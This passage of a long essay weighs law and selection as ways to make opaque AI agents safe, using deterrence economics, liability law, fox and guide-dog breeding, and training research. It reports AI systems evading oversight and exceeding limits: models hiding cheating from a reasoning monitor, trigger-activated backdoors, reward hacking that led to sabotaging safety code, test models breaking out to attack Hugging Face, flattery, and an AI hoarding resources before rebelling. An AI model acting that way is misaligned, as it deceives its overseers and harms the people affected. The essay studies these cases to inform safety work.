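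All these penalties work through people who understand money, prison and disgrace much as judges do. A corporation may reach conclusions that none of its members holds, but its members are the ones who fear the penalties. This weakens the argument from precedent, because law has made it safer to rely on agents with strange concepts largely by acting on people who share our concepts. It can do the same for AI only as far as some person can control what the AI does.

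### When a sanction is large enough

The economist Gary Becker said that he began thinking about crime when he was late to examine a student and had to decide whether to park illegally. In 1968 he set out the calculation in general form. Suppose that breaking a rule brings a gain G, and that the offender has a probability p of having to pay a sanction F. On average the offender ends up with G − pF, so the sanction deters only if

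pF > G, or F > G/p.

If a factory saves $1 million by dumping waste in a river and inspectors catch one dumper in five, the fine has to exceed $5 million to make dumping unprofitable on average. Criminologists mostly find that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty, so a government that saves money by employing fewer inspectors may not be able to make up for it by raising the fine.

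A fine also can't take more than the offender has. Steven Shavell, who studies law and economics, analysed this limit in 1986 as the problem of "judgment-proof" offenders. If a company with assets A does harm H and has a probability p of having to pay for it, its expected sanction is

p × min(H, A).

Suppose a company with $10 million causes $100 million of harm and has a 50% chance of being held liable. Its expected sanction is 0.5 × $10 million, or $5 million, whereas a company able to pay in full would expect to lose $50 million. The poorer company can therefore expect to profit from any activity that earns it more than $5 million, even though its victims lose $100 million. Raising the fine does not deter it because it cannot pay more than it has. Even if it were certain to lose in court, its expected sanction would rise only to $10 million, and its victims would recover only a tenth of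 their losses.

Lawmakers have several ways around this limit. They can require companies to buy insurance, as they do with drivers, or to hold a minimum amount of capital. They can threaten officers with prison, or set safety rules in advance and send inspectors. But they have often accepted the limit for very large harms. American nuclear operators share a pool of insurance and pledged payments worth roughly $16 billion, and Congress capped their liability at that amount.

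The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge AI companies for catastrophes in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company has been running a much greater risk. In a hypothetical case, a careless way of running an AI agent has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 million accident and a 1 in a million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The average loss is $10,000 from the accident and $1 million from the catastrophe. To make the company pay for the risk of catastrophe through lawsuits over the accident, a court would have to add $100 million to each award, which a large developer could pay. But the proposal depends on a smaller accident with the same cause happening first, and an AI that behaved well until it could do enormous harm would not cause one.

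### Software and the law of December 2026

Software companies have mostly protected themselves by contract. After the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited the company's liability to a few million dollars. A Georgia judge let most of Delta's claims go ahead in 2025, including one for gross negligence. Ordinary users, who click "accept" on a licence without reading it, can seldom afford such a lawsuit.

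The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), goes much further for individuals. Manufacturers have to pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. The law blog Inside Privacy lists AI and other software among the products covered, and psychological harm among the losses. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates while they still control the software.

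For opaque agents, the most important change may be in the rules of evidence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* mentions presumptions that favour claimants and wider duties on companies to disclose documents. If a case is too technical for a victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective, provided she shows that a defect is likely. She doesn't have to find the fault in the model, which few people outside the company could do. British subpostmasters faced the opposite presumption, that the software was working properly, when Horizon's figures were wrong.

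The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to change their own laws. Many will be late. In September, Baird (2026) counted three states that had finished and twelve with drafts, and on 4 December Januschewsky reported that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament. A directive binds governments, and a citizen generally can't use it directly to sue a company, so someone hurt by a new AI product in a late country may have to rely on the older law.

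The directive also doesn't cover much of the harm AI agents could cause. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an agent under its own name is liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for instance, leaves such losses with the customer. Businesses can't use the directive to recover their own losses either, so it would not have helped Delta. It also would not have helped Hugging Face, because the OpenAI models that broke into its systems in July were running in internal tests and were not yet on the market.

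The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over a company's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about such a law.

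### Choosing a country to retire in

Robin Hanson would rely on law even with robots far more capable than people. In 2009, most of his students told him they would want robots that were weak and easy to kill, while experts at a workshop that week mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the point. He argued that people who have to move abroad look for a country where they can earn a living without being robbed. They don't choose one because its people are stupid and sickly, or because of how its citizens answer surveys about their values.

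While robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson would want them to be as able as possible, provided they obey the law, because able partners have more to trade. Later, people may have few skills left to sell, and they will be more like retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees mostly need the locals to respect their property, and can live comfortably among people whose tastes they don't understand. Horses had neither savings nor property rights when cars replaced them, but Hanson added in his 2010 post on Overcoming Bias that modest human savings now could support many descendants if property rights are secure later.

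Katja Grace at first doubted that law could protect people from much more powerful AI. A strong agent seems to gain by robbing a weak one whenever the property is worth more than the effort of taking it plus whatever the victim would have gone on to produce. She partly changed her mind when she noticed that this reasoning covers only two agents. In a large group, law amounts to a commitment by nearly everyone to side with the victim, so a would-be robber faces their combined strength even if the victim has none.

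Grace thinks two things keep such a commitment stable, and neither depends on human nature. First, anyone who wants to abandon the law has to recruit a majority in secret, and each person approached has a reason to report the plot. Second, success would set a precedent, so members of a majority that had robbed one minority would have to wonder which of them might be next. Compassion also helps, and AI systems may not have it, but Grace suspects that it matters less.

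The danger of robbery is greatest where a clear line separates the victims from everyone else, because each robber can then expect the others to join in and to leave everyone else alone. In 1942, for example, the US government began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. Most were citizens, and many lost their homes and businesses. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1944. A 1948 law paid about $37 million for lost property, but Congress did not pass a law apologising and granting each survivor $20,000 until 1988. Property law otherwise carried on as before. Grace therefore thinks people would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-machine mixtures, all under one law, than on one side of a sharp line between humans and AI.

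Grace also gives a practical reason to prefer rules to values, which is that outsiders can more easily check whether a rule has been followed. Someone who asks a company for cheap red paint may find that it has poisoned a river. Outsiders can hardly judge whether the company's decisions match human values overall, but they can check whether its staff get proper breaks. Likewise, if an AI system were cleverer than its inspectors, nobody could follow all its reasoning, but people could still see whether it had broken a simple rule.

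None of this restrains an agent that is stronger than everyone else combined, as Grace accepts. Chesterman (2026) makes the same point in *From Slaves to Synths?*, where he notes that licences, liability and sanctions all presume that a state can enforce them. In Becker's terms, an agent that can defeat the police has reduced p to zero, so no fine is large enough to deter it. Grace's argument works better for a world with many AI systems of similar strength, but only if most of them keep siding with people. Their reasons to uphold the law for one another would protect people only as long as they did not draw the line Grace warns about.

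### Keeping people liable

The simplest policy for today's AI is to hold a company responsible for its agent, as a keeper is responsible for a dog. Air Canada tried to avoid this responsibility after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recounts the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

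States could make AI systems legal persons, as some have done for rivers and temples, but Chesterman thinks they should not. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell victims to sue the car, which has no assets (A = 0 in Shavell's model). Corporations are different, in Chesterman's view, because people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to human beings. He would instead require AI developers to make their systems traceable, oversee them strictly and set money aside for possible harm.

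Someone still has to decide how much care is enough. Blycha and colleagues argue that courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about, so a company may be liable even if nobody could have predicted what its agent did. Published reports describe agents exceeding their instructions, so companies that use them ought to know about such harm. The old rule for dogs made owners liable once they had warning that their dog was dangerous, and these reports would count as that warning. It remains unsettled whether companies should also pay when they have taken every reasonable precaution, as the keeper of an elephant must.

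On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's models, including the one on Hugging Face. It may soon test how much developers must do to protect the public. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, observes that nobody had attributed the unauthorised acts in such incidents to either the companies or the developers who set up the tests. A ruling against OpenAI would assign it some of that responsibility without making any AI system a legal person.

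### Which AI did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that people should often be liable but doubt that this will be enough. They imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI agents from several companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs list an agent that nobody claims, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

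The law would first have to tie each act by an AI agent to a human being, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identification. It would allow a court to ask whether the user, the developer or somebody else had been careless, but perhaps nobody had been. If a shop worker murders a customer, a court may hold the employer liable for careless hiring, but a legal system that could never punish the worker could not deter the person best able to prevent the crime. Arbel and colleagues think the same will be true of AI agents that make thousands of decisions no human reviews.

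Punishing an AI requires "thick" identification, working out which AI systems share a set of stable goals. Arbel and colleagues explain why using twins, Anna and Betty. Betty misbehaves and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy when either gets what she wants, punishing only one won't work either, and they can hide their money with the twin the court leaves alone. Copies of an AI model might resemble either pair, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

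Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which human beings would own and AI systems would run. It would work as follows:

1. A human owner registers the A-corp, which can hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key. Any act signed with the key counts legally as the A-corp's own.
3. The manager can give other AI systems limited permissions, for instance to spend up to $100.
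4. Banks and sellers check each signature against a public registry, and investigators can trace it back to the owner.
5. If the A-corp does harm, a court can take its money, which it needs to buy the computing power its AI systems run on.

The first four steps address thin identification, and Arbel and colleagues rely on the fifth for thick identification. A manager that shares its key with an AI whose goals differ may lose everything, so it has a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money. Those that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals, and no judge has to decide how many AIs each one contains. Even a system whose goals don't include obeying the law would obey it to protect its assets.

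This is the purest version of premise 3 in the argument from precedent, since it needs no knowledge of the agents' internal representations, but it needs the agents to respond to the threat. In the tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted its behavior to the chance of future rounds, while GPT-4o mini did not. A fine won't deter an agent that ignores it. The manager also can't be sure of keeping what it earns because, as Arbel and colleagues concede, an owner who dislikes how an A-corp spends its money could take the assets and close it down.

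Shavell's limit is a more serious problem. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit owners' losses to what they had invested, to encourage people to use A-corps. An A-corp with $10 million that could do $100 million of harm would then face an expected sanction of $5 million, the same as any other company. Courts could pursue the owner if the A-corp had far too little capital, as they sometimes do with ordinary companies, but a minimum level of capital or compulsory insurance would be more reliable. Chesterman accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI on similar conditions, so the two proposals differ mainly over whether a sanction should be designed to influence the AI as well as its owner.

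One objection is that an AI might run its A-corp honestly, using it to gather resources, until it was strong enough to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would want resources anyway and would otherwise acquire them in less visible ways. Authorities can watch and confiscate an A-corp's property. A lawful way to prosper also makes rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop a rebel. A-corps would also have to develop ways of monitoring their own AI workers, and people could use the same tools to monitor A-corps.

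The point about visibility is persuasive as long as the authorities remain stronger, though they can see how much an A-corp owns more easily than what it intends. The point about prosperity is less convincing, because wealth gives an AI more to lose by rebelling but also a better chance of winning. The hope that other A-corps would step in depends, like Grace's argument, on those A-corps not siding with the rebel.

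### Agents that refuse to break the law

Rather than depend on threats, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to design AI agents that obey the law. Their paper, *Law-Following AI*, warns that agents as competent as human experts could commit many of the crimes that people commit with computers. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal, saying that an agent should refuse an illegal act even when the act would benefit the person it works for.

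Human agents already have a duty to obey the law, even when their employers tell them not to. An accountant who falsifies the books on her employer's orders can go to prison, so she has a reason to refuse, and an employer who wants to commit fraud has to find someone willing to take the risk. An AI agent that obeyed every order would help with the fraud without risking punishment. The danger is greatest in governments, where officials have sometimes prevented abuses by refusing orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore calls for proof that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before anyone gives them government power.

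A reader objected to Hanson that if developers can make robots value obedience to the law, they could presumably give them other values too. That may be so, but people disagree less about what the law forbids than about what is good. Developers also would not have to include every law. An earlier series of posts, *Law-Following AI 1*, defined the goal as compliance with a specified set of human-made rules.

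Even a short list of laws contains concepts that an agent could misapply. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. People can use such rules because they agree about the plain cases and have a rough idea of what the rule is for. An agent that agreed with them about cars might still apply the rule to other cases in a way no judge would.

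However, the agent may not need to think in legal concepts if it can predict how judges will apply them. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that anyone who wants to know the law should look at it as a bad man would, caring only about what the courts will do to him. An A-corp's manager would be in much the same position. Modelling the human concept could be enough, as with the machine that inferred Alice's taste in coffee.

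Court rulings are hardest to predict where existing law gives courts little guidance. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on intent and other states of mind, which lawyers can't straightforwardly attribute to AI systems. Fraud, for example, usually requires an intention to deceive. Legislators also never banned some acts because they are harmless when a person does them, even though AI can do them at a speed and scale that causes harm. Looking up one stranger's address does little damage, but a million AI agents could compile a file on everyone in a country without breaking any law that a court had yet applied to them.

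An agent can also predict the verdict correctly and still act illegally. Similarly, Mythos 5 attacked a target that it recognised, when asked, as out of bounds. A plain prohibition restrained it more than evidence that the target was a real person did. Developers might therefore do better to give agents a few explicit prohibitions than to hope that they will apply the whole law unprompted, although an agent with such a list could still harm people in ways that nobody had thought to forbid.

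## Selection over generations

People kept gentle dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. They bred from dogs that behaved well, and killed or drove away many that bit. Selection over generations means repeatedly keeping and copying the agents that behave well and discarding the rest. A breeder only has to recognise good conduct, so selection can produce it without anyone understanding what causes it. This would support premise 3 of the argument from precedent, that safety comes from outside an agent's internal representations.

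However, selection favours the traits that led people to keep an agent, and these may have little to do with safety. Breeders gave bulldogs flat faces because buyers liked them, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula:

R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the chosen parents' average score minus the whole population's average. The heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variation that comes from the separate effects of genes, which parents pass on dependably. The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

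Suppose a guide-dog school scores its dogs for calmness in traffic, and they average 10 points. If the school breeds from dogs that average 12, S is 2. With a heritability of 0.3, R is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the puppies will average 10.6. The other 1.4 points of the parents' advantage came from a good upbringing, luck on the day of the test, or combinations of genes that rarely pass intact to a puppy. If S and heritability stay the same, the average reaches 13 after five generations.

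The breeder doesn't need to know what any gene does, or how a dog's brain represents a lorry. The breeder can even estimate heritability (h²) from scores alone. If parents who score 2 points above average have puppies who score 0.6 above, h² is 0.3.

The equation predicts a generation's average score, but a blind person relies on one particular dog. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a dog needs 12 points to work safely, then 16% of the dogs are good enough at the start and 69% are after five generations. The school would still have to find and reject nearly a third of the dogs.

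### Siberian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, hoping to repeat the domestication of the dog quickly. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His colleague Lyudmila Trut tested hundreds of foxes a year, as she describes in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. She walked up to each cage in gloves two inches thick, opened the door and put a stick inside. Most of the early foxes attacked or cowered. She bred from the few that stayed calm, and avoided mating close relatives.

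Some fox pups in the fourth and fifth generations wagged their tails when Trut approached. In the sixth, 2% whined for human attention and licked people as dogs do. *Foxes and hounds* (Petsko, 2006) reports that this share rose to 18% by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. Trut estimated it at about 70% after 58 generations.

The breeder's equation makes this speed less surprising. Petsko reports that the researchers typically kept about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. On a bell curve, the top 5% average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% average 1.40, so the parents together would average 1.73. With a heritability of 0.3, each generation would gain about half a standard deviation, and ten generations would gain about five. The average fox in the tenth generation would be as calm as the calmest of ten million foxes from the original population. Real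 gains usually slow as breeders use up the variation, but selection can produce an animal that no one could have found by searching the original population.

The researchers also bred a line for aggression and moved embryos between tame and aggressive mothers. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. Trut remembers an aggressive vixen growling at her tame foster pups as they ran to greet people, then picking them up by the neck and throwing them back into the nest.

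Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, showed that the foxes in Belyaev's domestication experiment descended from farmed animals on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Farmers there had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Popular accounts often wrongly say that Belyaev started with wild foxes and turned them into pets in ten generations. Most wild foxes would not breed in captivity, and females often ate their young, so the farmers' stock came from foxes that bred and raised their young. A photograph from 1922 shows a farmer holding a fox in his arms. When Belyaev tried the same experiment with wild river otters, few of them bred and he gave up.

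Lord and colleagues do not dispute that selection made the foxes tamer. They argue that it worked quickly because friendliness was already present in the population, and breeders had only to make it common. Similarly, an AI model that has learned from human text can already write like a patient nurse or a swindler. Later training makes some of these characters more likely than others, and it may work quickly for the same reason, but undesirable characters are also present from the start.

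Trut selected foxes for calmness towards a person at the cage door. This was close to selecting for safety for people who handle caged foxes, but it was less informative about how a fox would behave outside the cage. In 1974 she moved into a small house with a fox called Pushinka, who had never been aggressive to a human. One evening Pushinka heard footsteps, ran at a night guard and barked at him like a guard dog. Trut was touched and took this as loyalty, though the guard might have seen it differently. Tests with a stick had not predicted the behaviour.

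### Guide dogs

Guide-dog schools select for safety more directly than almost anyone, because a dog that walks its owner into traffic has failed at its job. Schools also train dogs to disobey a command to step in front of a car. Good dogs were hard to find at first. In *The New Knowledge of Dog Behavior* (1963), Clarence Pfaffenberger recalled that in the 1940s only about 9% of the dogs that started training at Guide Dogs for the Blind, a Californian school, finished it. By the late 1950s about 90% did.

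Breeding contributed to this, but so did better rearing and a set of tests for puppies. A puppy that failed the tests never started training, so some of the rejections had moved to an earlier stage. Today, after many decades of choosing the parents carefully, schools that breed their own dogs commonly find that half to three-quarters of the puppies qualify.

The Seeing Eye, a guide dog school in New Jersey, also bred its dogs to reduce hip dysplasia, a malformed joint that can end a dog's working life. The geneticist Eldin Leighton reported in 1997 that in fewer than five generations the share of dogs affected fell from 55% to 24% in German shepherds and from 30% to 10% in Labradors. Because breeding has not eliminated the condition, the school also examines every dog and finds other homes for the ones that fall short. A blind person can rely on the school's dogs because of both the breeding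 and the screening.

### Firms that survive

The economist Armen Alchian applied similar reasoning to companies in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists often assumed that firms maximise their profits, although no owner can know in advance which decision will be the most profitable. Alchian thought economists could do without this assumption, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses close, whatever their owners' reasons were. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew where the stations were could predict which road would still have travellers on it, without knowing what any of them were thinking.

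Selection can explain how people predict agents they don't understand, but it doesn't ensure that those agents are safe. The firms that survive in a market are the ones that make money, whatever else they do. A market selects for safety only when harming people costs a firm money soon enough to affect its survival. Diseases caused by asbestos usually appear decades after a person breathes in the fibres. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, profited from asbestos for most of a century while it was killing people, until lawsuits drove the company to file for bankruptcy in 1982.

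Markets are also poor at copying successful firms. A breeder's gains add up because puppies resemble their parents. Someone who leaves a well-run airline to start another takes some good habits along, but the new firm doesn't inherit the old one's safety record. Markets are therefore better at removing bad firms than at gradually building very good ones. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes markets in roughly this role, as a backstop for other ways of planning. A firm can organise its work however it likes, and the market eventually corrects it if the plan loses money.

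Software improves in use because people report failures and programmers fix them, which removes the common faults first. In a 1984 study of nine IBM products, Edward Adams found that about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. A program with a thousand such faults would fail about once every five years. Repairs can also make things worse. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Zuoning Yin and colleagues found that 15% to 24% of the fixes they sampled in large operating systems were wrong.

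Users mostly report problems that annoy them. The Heartbleed flaw, which let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers, was in widely used encryption software for two years before researchers announced it in April 2014. Websites worked normally, so users had no reason to complain. Programmers found the flaw by examining the code and fixed it because they understood it. This makes software a weaker example of blind selection than dogs.

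### Is training more like evolution or breeding?

AI development involves selection at two stages. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This is selection only in a loose sense, because the algorithm gradually changes one model instead of choosing among many. Developers then compare finished versions and decide which to release, much as a dog-training school decides which dogs may work.

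Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a pessimistic comparison between training and natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting things that used to lead to descendants, such as sex and sweet food, and then invented contraception and ice cream. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the book's website, adds that sperm banks have to pay their donors and that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children.

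Training might go wrong in the same way. Suppose developers reward a model for being helpful, and it comes to pursue cheerful replies from users. Both goals lead to similar behavior while the model can only answer questions. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in the *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predict that a smarter AI that "invented new options for itself" would find things it liked better than cheerful users. The review objects that the book barely justifies this prediction. A creature that evolved to like berries may unexpectedly like ice cream, but ice cream is still sweet, so the surprise is fairly small.

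Other writers think dog breeding is a closer comparison to AI training than human evolution is, because developers choose both the situations a model is trained on and the behavior they reward, while no one chose either for early humans. People bred dogs to behave well around people, not to have as many puppies as possible in every conceivable environment, and most breeds seldom attack anyone unprovoked.

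On this view, training should work better than breeding. A breeder has to wait for useful traits to appear by chance, while gradient descent adjusts all of a model's weights in response to its mistakes. A language model can also describe fairly well what its developers want, whereas a dog's genome contains no description of the ideal companion. Training can tie the model's conduct to its description, for example by teaching it to recognise a user's delusion and gently question it. Developers can also reward better behaviour than people usually manage, whereas the human brain's reward system often reinforces cruelty or cheating.

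Supporters of the comparison admit that it has limits. A model can understand what its developers want and act otherwise. Developers can reward the wrong behaviour, such as flattery, because users enjoy it. A dog made vastly more intelligent might also be a poor guardian of humanity, because it might decide that it would be happier with ideal owners of its own design.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, also prefers the comparison with breeding. He imagines breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction. He thinks they would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of them kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only far beyond that range. Nobody has tried this, and Christiano calls his conclusion tentative.

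Defenders of the evolution analogy reply that breeding leaves out the most dangerous change, a large increase in the options available. Humans went from having little power to alter their surroundings to being able to alter almost everything. An AI model may likewise go from answering questions to having the chance to run its own factories, and many of its new options will satisfy whatever it pursues better than obedience does. Developers can't easily test for this, for the same reasons a ruler can't easily test a disloyal general. Giving the general one battalion at a time reveals little about what the general would do with the whole army, and a general who is offered a fake throne will probably notice.

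The reply is right about new options, but dogs have faced them too. Shepherds bred collies to chase and head off moving sheep long before there were cars, and some collies now chase cars. Breeding therefore has the same problem as evolution, but the owner of a collie that chases cars can put it on a lead, retrain it or choose a calmer puppy next time. So the outcome depends on whether people notice the new behaviour while they can still correct it.

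### What the selector can see

Tigers look bright orange to humans, but deer can't tell orange from green. A tiger in the undergrowth is therefore hard for deer to spot, so natural selection hasn't favored greener tigers. Developers might overlook an equally conspicuous trait in a model if it didn't affect any of their test results.

The behaviour that breeders see in an animal is usually a fair guide to how it behaves elsewhere. A fox that stays calm when a stick enters its cage is probably calm in general, and it doesn't know that its reaction affects whether it will be bred. But an AI model may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. Christiano accepts that at some level of ability, a very wide range of motives would lead to good behaviour in training, because behaving well lets a model keep its influence. Selection can't distinguish between these motives if they all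 produce the same behaviour.

Developers have an advantage over breeders because they can read some of a model's reasoning and use it in selection, but they can easily lose this advantage. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its intention to cheat. When they penalised it for writing such thoughts, it kept cheating but mostly stopped mentioning it. The penalty had selected for reasoning that looked honest to the monitor. They advised developers to use the reasoning only for monitoring, not for training.

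### Traits nobody selected

Breeders often get traits they didn't choose, because one gene can affect several traits. Their equation has a second version for this. Let C be the genetic covariance between the selected trait and another one, which measures how far genes that raise the first also raise or lower the second. If V is the total variance of the selected trait, the other trait changes in each generation by

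S × C/V.

In the guide-dog school example, S is 2 and V is 4, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the genes that make dogs calm also make them less willing to disobey a dangerous command, with a covariance of −0.8. Willingness to disobey then falls by 2 × 0.8/4 = 0.4 points a generation. After five generations the dogs are 3 points calmer but 2 points less willing to refuse a command to step in front of a car, and the school will find this out only if it measures both traits.

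The foxes are the most famous example of traits changing without being selected for, but probably not a good one. Belyaev's tame line had more white patches than the unselected line (12% of foxes against 1%) and more curled tails (9% against 1%), and many biologists concluded that tameness brings such features with it. Lord and colleagues point out that the Canadian farmers had already bred foxes for white markings. Chance alone can also produce large differences in populations this small. Nobody had shown that tamer foxes within the line were more likely to have the patches.

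Poultry breeders usually bred from the individual hens that laid the most eggs, but in a shared cage a hen can outdo the others by pecking them, sometimes to death. The geneticist William Muir instead selected whole cages according to how well the group did. In 1996 he reported that annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 9% in the fourth, while eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Developers who reward each AI agent only for finishing its own task may similarly favor agents that succeed at the others' expense, and they could try rewarding the group instead.

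AI models can change in stranger ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without warning the user. On eight preselected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. These included recommendations that AI enslave humans and dangerous suggestions for a bored user. The original model and one trained on secure code gave such answers 0% of the time.

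In another control, a model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. That model gave almost no hostile answers. Both models had learned to write identical code, so the difference came from what the code implied about the assistant writing it. This is awkward for premise 3, because the rewarded output was not enough to predict what a model learned from an example, which depended on how the model represented it. Defenders can answer that Betley and colleagues discovered the problem by asking the model questions, without examining its internals.

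The researchers might easily have missed this behavior. In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. About half its answers to the same questions were hostile when the marker was present, but fewer than one in a thousand were without it. A tester who didn't know about the marker would have passed the model.

Later research produced a stronger effect and partly explained it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) got up to 40% misaligned answers by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and saw the effect even in very small models. Researchers at OpenAI found activity inside affected models that they linked to a "toxic persona". The same activity was strong when models processed quotations from morally dubious characters.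 Training on a few hundred harmless examples mostly restored good behaviour. The model had apparently generalised from bad code to a bad character, as many people would when judging a colleague. In this case, the familiarity of the model's concepts helped researchers understand the failure, but also helped cause it.

These experiments used training data that no sensible developer would choose. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training, some of which it could pass by cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. In 12% of runs where it was asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried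 to sabotage the work.

Standard safety training then corrected the model's behaviour in conversations, which it covered, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Breeders can't use this method because they can't explain to a hen that pecking is acceptable only in a particular cage.

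### Jumps between generations

A change of half a standard deviation per generation is slow enough for a breeder to notice problems early. If the fox pups in one litter bite more than their parents did, they are still about as large and intelligent as their parents. Breeders have also never had to keep an animal tame while making it more intelligent than themselves.

AI developers want each generation to be more capable, and the gains can be large. Conduct that was harmless in OpenAI's earlier models could do far more damage in a model as skilled at cyberattacks as Astra. A new model may also resemble its predecessor less than a puppy resembles its parents. Affonso, for example, found that cooperation almost disappeared from one small OpenAI model to a later one.

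Yudkowsky expects sudden gains in ability, partly because humans overtook other primates so quickly. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that this leap had causes peculiar to evolution. Most animals pass on nearly nothing of what they learn, so each generation starts again. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, it accumulated far faster than genes could change. AI training lacks this source of sudden gains, because models already learn from humanity's accumulated writing. Christiano similarly argues that training need not leap from low to high ability, and that developers can keep training a model's conduct as its intelligence gradually increases.

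This is a good reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human leap. It is less reassuring about ordinary jumps, which can come from a larger training run or just from giving a model new tools. Developers could reduce these jumps by checking a model's conduct often during training and stopping when it gets worse, as a breeder would pause after a bad litter, but this would slow their progress.

### Failures a breeder can afford

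Trut could test hundreds of aggressive foxes because thick gloves protected her. For selection to work, people must survive failures and learn from them, so it cannot work when failures are too large to repair. Isolated test environments are meant to provide similar protection when testing AI models, but one failed to contain OpenAI's models before the Hugging Face break-in.

Christiano, unlike Yudkowsky, expects people to learn a great deal before that point by experimenting on smaller failures. But he observes that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, and that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment. In a market like Alchian's, the companies with the best products would then survive, and nothing would force them to solve alignment until it was too late.

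Users select as well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who tried it in advance seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Although the ratings had favoured approval over good advice, the failure was quick and easy to correct, so selection worked much as it does with dogs.

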